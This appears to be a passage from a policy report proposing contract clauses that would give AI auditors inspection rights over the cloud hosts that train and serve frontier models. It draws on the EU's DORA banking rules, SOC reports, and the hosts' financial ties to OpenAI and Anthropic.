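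A government's relationship with a lab can also make the government too hostile. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published a critical report on Claude that month, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the dispute had affected it.

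Buying a product can make a government more demanding, though. Officials who use a model for sensitive work have good reason to want its faults found, and a large customer can insist on better access. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board severely criticised Microsoft, even though the federal government was one of the company's major customers. The board included private experts and published its report. If an AI evaluator did the same, a purchasing department would find it harder to suppress the evaluator's findings.

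### More hosts, more shared interests

When Microsoft was OpenAI's only host, its conflict of interest was large but easy to identify. Deals and filings show that the three biggest cloud companies now all have ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Host | Investments in the two labs | Computing sold to them | Models it resells | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 25% of OpenAI; a smaller stake in Anthropic | OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | MAI |
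| Amazon | Anthropic; a planned $50 billion in OpenAI | At least $110.0 billion from Anthropic; chip capacity for OpenAI | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Nova |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic before its latest investment | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic; some services for OpenAI | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Gemini |

A host that sells models from several labs is probably under less pressure in a dispute about one model, which makes it easier for the host to be honest about that lab. If an inspection delayed an OpenAI model, Amazon could sell its customers Claude instead, and its investment in Anthropic might even gain value. Microsoft could do the same, though its much larger stake in OpenAI would still put pressure on it.

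The shared interests matter more when a finding or a rule affects every lab. If regulators proposed a month of outside testing before each release, all three hosts could expect slower sales and lower returns on their investments, and they would also have reason to oppose the rule because they develop models themselves. A government would have few large cloud companies to choose from if it wanted neutral advice or machines for independent tests. Oracle does not develop a frontier model, but OpenAI is one of its biggest customers.

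Ending exclusivity seems to have made each host less dependent on a single lab but given more large cloud companies a stake in the outcome. This helps an auditor who can compare several hosts' records, but not one who needs a single disinterested host.

Smaller stakes may also be harder for outsiders to follow. Microsoft publishes its revenue from OpenAI because the accounting method it uses for its stake makes OpenAI a related party. It has not published a similar figure for Anthropic, in which it owns a much smaller stake. Accountants usually apply that method to stakes of 20% or more. Microsoft's share of OpenAI shrank last year as OpenAI restructured and raised money from others. If it falls below 20%, Microsoft may eventually be able to stop disclosing this revenue.

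## Contract terms that would extend audit rights to the host

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem when banks moved their records to the cloud. They had been able to inspect a bank's own computer room, but the machines now belonged to Amazon or Microsoft, which they did not regulate. The European Union addressed this in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA sets many of the terms that a financial firm's cloud contract must contain, and it puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision.

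### What a European bank's cloud contract must contain

DORA covers banks, insurers and investment firms. Article 30 (EUR-Lex text) requires every contract for technology services to specify where the supplier will store the data. The supplier must help with any incident involving its service, free or at a price fixed in advance, and cooperate fully with the firm's regulators and anyone they appoint. The contract must also ensure that the firm gets its data back in a usable form if the supplier fails or the contract ends.

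Stronger terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as payments. The bank, its supervisor and an outside auditor appointed by the bank then get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier cannot use another contract to limit those rights. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance.

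The EU's detailed rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier arrange a joint inspection instead of each sending its own inspectors. This saves banks money and spares the supplier dozens of nearly identical visits. Banks may also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, but they cannot rely on these alone indefinitely. They must keep the right to carry out their own audits and to ask for changes in what the supplier's reports cover.

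### Direct supervision of the hosts

On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list includes European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as Oracle's Dutch company, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* It does not include SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic.

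The supervisor in charge of a critical supplier can demand documents, including contracts, and can enter and seal its premises. If the supplier refuses, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is up to about $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total. This total is roughly 0.5% of annual turnover, well below the 3% in the EU AI Act.

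The supervisor can only recommend changes to how the supplier works. But if the supplier ignores a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. That would probably worry a cloud provider more than a fine.

So far this supervision has mostly been preparation. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the European Banking Authority (EBA) became lead overseer of all 19 suppliers. Examination teams and draft plans for 2026 were in place by the end of 2025, and fees were due from 2026. According to PwC Legal, the authorities had taken no enforcement action by mid-2026, and their supervision will really be tested when they recommend changes that force suppliers to rewrite contracts.

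DORA would also be of limited use to someone investigating a frontier model. An inspection outside the EU must relate directly to services for European financial firms, the supplier must consent, and the foreign country's authority must not object. The EBA could therefore examine how Bedrock serves a French bank, but it could hardly insist on entering Amazon's site in Indiana to check a training run. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Because DORA is concerned with outages and security, a supervisor would also have little reason to ask whether a model deceives its users.

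Labs may soon come under the same supervision. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, but a supplier can apply for designation itself. The authorities then have six months to decide. If Anthropic and Amazon were both under DORA, one supervisor could question both about the same service, at least where European financial firms used it.

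### American and British rules

American bank regulators have had a similar power since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. They can examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. Their 2023 guidance encourages banks to negotiate audit rights but, unlike DORA, does not require any particular clause.

Britain's approach is closer to the EU's. The Bank of England's supervisors expect banks to secure audit and access rights in important outsourcing contracts, and since 2025 British regulators have had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. Business Quarter reports that British and European authorities signed a memorandum in January 2026 on cooperating in overseeing these suppliers.

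### What a control report can replace

A bank's financial auditor rarely visits the data centre that stores the bank's accounts. Instead, the cloud provider hires an accounting firm to examine its controls and write a report that all its customers' auditors can use. In the United States, this is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements, while a SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, any of four other subjects, such as confidentiality.

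Suppose the provider claims that a manager approves everyone who gets administrator access. The accounting firm takes a sample of administrators, looks for the approvals and lists any that are missing. A "type 1" report covers only whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The bank's auditor checks that the report covers the systems the bank used and the period when it used them, then tests the controls that the report assumes the bank operates itself, such as closing the accounts of people who leave.

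A SOC 2 report can leave out the provider's subcontractors, and the period it covers may end months before a safety auditor needs it. The firm that prepares it also tests only a sample, so a clean report doesn't prove that nobody misused their access. The omissions are larger for a frontier model, because an ordinary SOC 2 report would not show how many chips a lab used for a training run or whether the copy of a model in a managed service matched the lab's own.

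A lab could ask its host to have the accounting firm test whether the host's records of chip hours are accurate and whether anyone outside an approved list could reach the machines running the lab's model. Every lab on that host could then use the results, and no outsider would have to touch the machines.

### Six clauses for a lab and its host

The banking rules can be adapted into contract terms for AI. The periods in this table are suggestions. The 180-day period matches the standard retention period Microsoft adopted for its security logs after the 2023 email theft, and the five-year period matches how long signatories of the EU's code of practice keep incident documents.

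| Clause | What the host would promise | Nearest term in DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to inspection | Admit the lab's auditor to relevant records and systems within 10 business days, or give a written reason and offer an alternative | Rights of access, inspection and audit |
| Preservation of logs | Keep administrator and network logs for 180 days and records of chip use for five years; stop deletion within 24 hours of a notice | None this specific |
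| Cooperation after an incident | Copy affected disks before anyone rebuilds them; supply records and staff at a price fixed in advance | Help with incidents |
| Access for named authorities | Answer listed government bodies directly, without waiting for the lab's permission | Cooperation with supervisors and their appointees |
| Confidentiality | Let auditors and authorities see contracts and records under a secrecy agreement; keep audit material from the host's own model developers | No other contract may limit an audit |
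| Survival | Keep these duties in force for two years after the contract ends, and longer for the five-year records | Return of data and a transition period |

A lab can change hosts quickly, as Anthropic could under its 90-day notice terms with SpaceX. Without the survival clause, SpaceX might then have no duty to keep the records of a model that Anthropic was still selling.

The clause on incidents should also leave the scope of the investigation open. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. An investigator can't know at the start which records will matter, so it makes more sense for the clause to define the accounts and dates covered than the questions to be answered.

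A lab and its host can agree to ignore a contract between them. An auditor who did not sign the contract usually can't sue to enforce it, and the lab might prefer not to. The contract could reduce this problem by giving the auditor and the listed authorities their own right to enforce the terms, and by requiring the companies to notify those authorities before changing the terms. The companies would still be free not to sign such terms, whereas DORA makes audit clauses compulsory for banks.

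### One lab, one training host and three sales channels

In the running example, the lab would need the clauses in its contracts with both hosts. That probably means three contracts, because a host's agreement to rent out chips is often separate from its agreement to sell a model.

| Activity | Contract that needs the clauses | What the auditor would gain | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
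| Training at Host A | Computing contract with Host A | Chips, hours and administrator access during the 90-day run | Training data and test results, which only the lab can supply |
| The lab's own service | Computing contract with Host A | Records of administrator access and of data leaving the machines | Any prompts the lab has deleted |
| Host A's managed service | Sales contract with Host A | Evidence of which version ran and how Host A converted the weights | Customers' prompts, unless the customer agrees or the law requires disclosure |
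| Host B's managed service | Sales contract with Host B | The same evidence from Host B | The same, plus records that only the insurer keeps |

To fully check the lab's figure of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the auditor would need the records in the first row to show how busy the chips were. The contract should therefore say whether Host A must measure this.

The clauses would help less in the earlier hospital case, where an attacker used all three services on 1 March and the hospital found the break-in on 15 April. A preservation notice sent that day would save any flagged prompt at Host A, but not the conversation the lab had already deleted. Both hosts would still have network and administrator logs until 28 August. If those logs included the addresses customers connected from, investigators would be much more likely to discover that one person had used all three accounts.

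If the insurer is in the EU, it may already have some of these rights. Handling claims is probably an important function for an insurer, so DORA would require its contract with Host B to include inspection and audit rights. The insurer could then ask how Host B ran the model and what it recorded. But the insurer could not pass its rights to the lab's auditor just because the auditor would find them useful, and DORA would not let the insurer examine the training at Host A.

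### Security and other customers' privacy

A host could reasonably worry about letting more people near machines that hold several labs' weights. But most of the evidence in the table is records, which the host can export without letting anyone near a running model. Auditors could visit only to settle questions that the records cannot, such as whether an undisclosed row of machines exists.

For the more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. They also cite a test in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used software called PySyft on protected Nvidia chips to keep each side's material hidden from the other. The test used only small systems not in commercial use, so it doesn't yet show that the method can handle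 a frontier model.

Privacy is a harder objection, because a cloud provider's logs can reveal what other customers are doing. EIOPA, one of the three EU authorities, published a question from someone who found DORA's "unrestricted rights of access" "very troublesome" and apparently in conflict with another law. DORA's right to agree on alternative assurance is a sensible answer, and an AI contract could copy it. For example, the host might have an independent firm extract only the lab's records and certify that the extract was complete.

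Goyal and colleagues hope that labs and auditors can trade one resource for another, such as more data in place of deeper access, but this trade failed in their own test for false reporting. A host that refuses an inspection should therefore have to show that the alternative it offers could detect the problem the auditor is looking for.

### Cost and bargaining power

For the largest labs, the cost is small. If inspecting a host cost $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit at their second level, it would come to less than 0.001% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon. The same inspection would add 20% to the computing bill of a small lab that spent $5 million a year on computing. If ten such labs shared the audit, each would pay $100,000, or 2% of its computing bill.

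Pooling audits is more awkward for labs than for banks, because the size of a training run can reveal a lab's plans to its competitors. The labs could share findings about common controls, such as who can enter the building and whether the meters are accurate. Each lab's own records would go only to its own auditor.

Smaller labs would also struggle to get these clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic buy enough computing to negotiate, but a start-up usually has to accept the host's standard terms. DORA partly solves this for banks, because any supplier that wants to support their important functions must accept the clauses. It also requires both sides to consider standard clauses written by public authorities. A similar set for AI would save small labs from drafting their own and make a host's refusal easier to notice.

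DORA lets the smallest financial firms delegate their audit rights to an independent auditor appointed by the supplier. A similar arrangement would be cheap for small labs too, but the host would choose its own inspector. Assigning auditors at random from an approved list, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would be safer.

Even a large lab with the bargaining power to demand these terms may not want them. It would be paying for evidence that might delay its own product, and its host may also be one of its largest shareholders.

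### Rights that nobody uses

A bank can have a strong audit clause and never send an auditor, and there are few good public figures on how often this happens. Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, notes that customers of cloud software often have limited visibility into their suppliers' security controls. According to Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*, about 29% of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported for 2025 came from failures at outside suppliers. Neither fact shows that banks neglected their audit rights, since a supplier can fail soon after a thorough audit. But the EU bans relying only on suppliers' reports, which suggests that its rule-makers expected some banks to do so.

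Even an unused audit right has some value, because a bank can demand records after an incident without first negotiating for them. A fixed timetable would make the clause more useful. DORA requires banks to decide in advance how often they will audit, and a lab's contract could likewise require an inspection every year and after any serious incident. If the lab also published the dates, outsiders could tell when it missed one.

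### Proposals so far

Researchers have proposed parts of this arrangement, but no one seems to have published a set of audit clauses for a contract between a lab and its host. Heim and colleagues propose customer checks that would rest mainly on regulation. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on what auditors may examine, how they may store it and when a company can restrict their access, with independent mediators to settle disputes. These agreements are between the auditor and the lab, so they would not bind a host.

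*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) comes closer to auditing hosts directly. It describes audits that would use a cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage data to add up the computing each customer received. These audits would be used to enforce possible American limits on how much computing foreign cloud providers may supply to restricted customers. The provider would compile the records and do the calculation itself, so an auditor who doubted the total would still need the right to see the original logs.

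No lab or host has publicly adopted such terms, although unpublished contracts may include some of them. The labs also commit to little outside auditing in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these policies on external audit and gave OpenAI 50%, for requiring outsiders to validate its security controls and test its safeguards. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. These policies may have changed since, but a lab that has not committed to a full outside audit of itself is unlikely to require its host to undergo one.

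The basic idea would be mostly familiar to the hosts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft must already accept inspection and audit clauses to support important functions of European banks. Governments could use their purchasing power in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require audits of frontier AI, and a buyer could extend that requirement to the machines that run the model.
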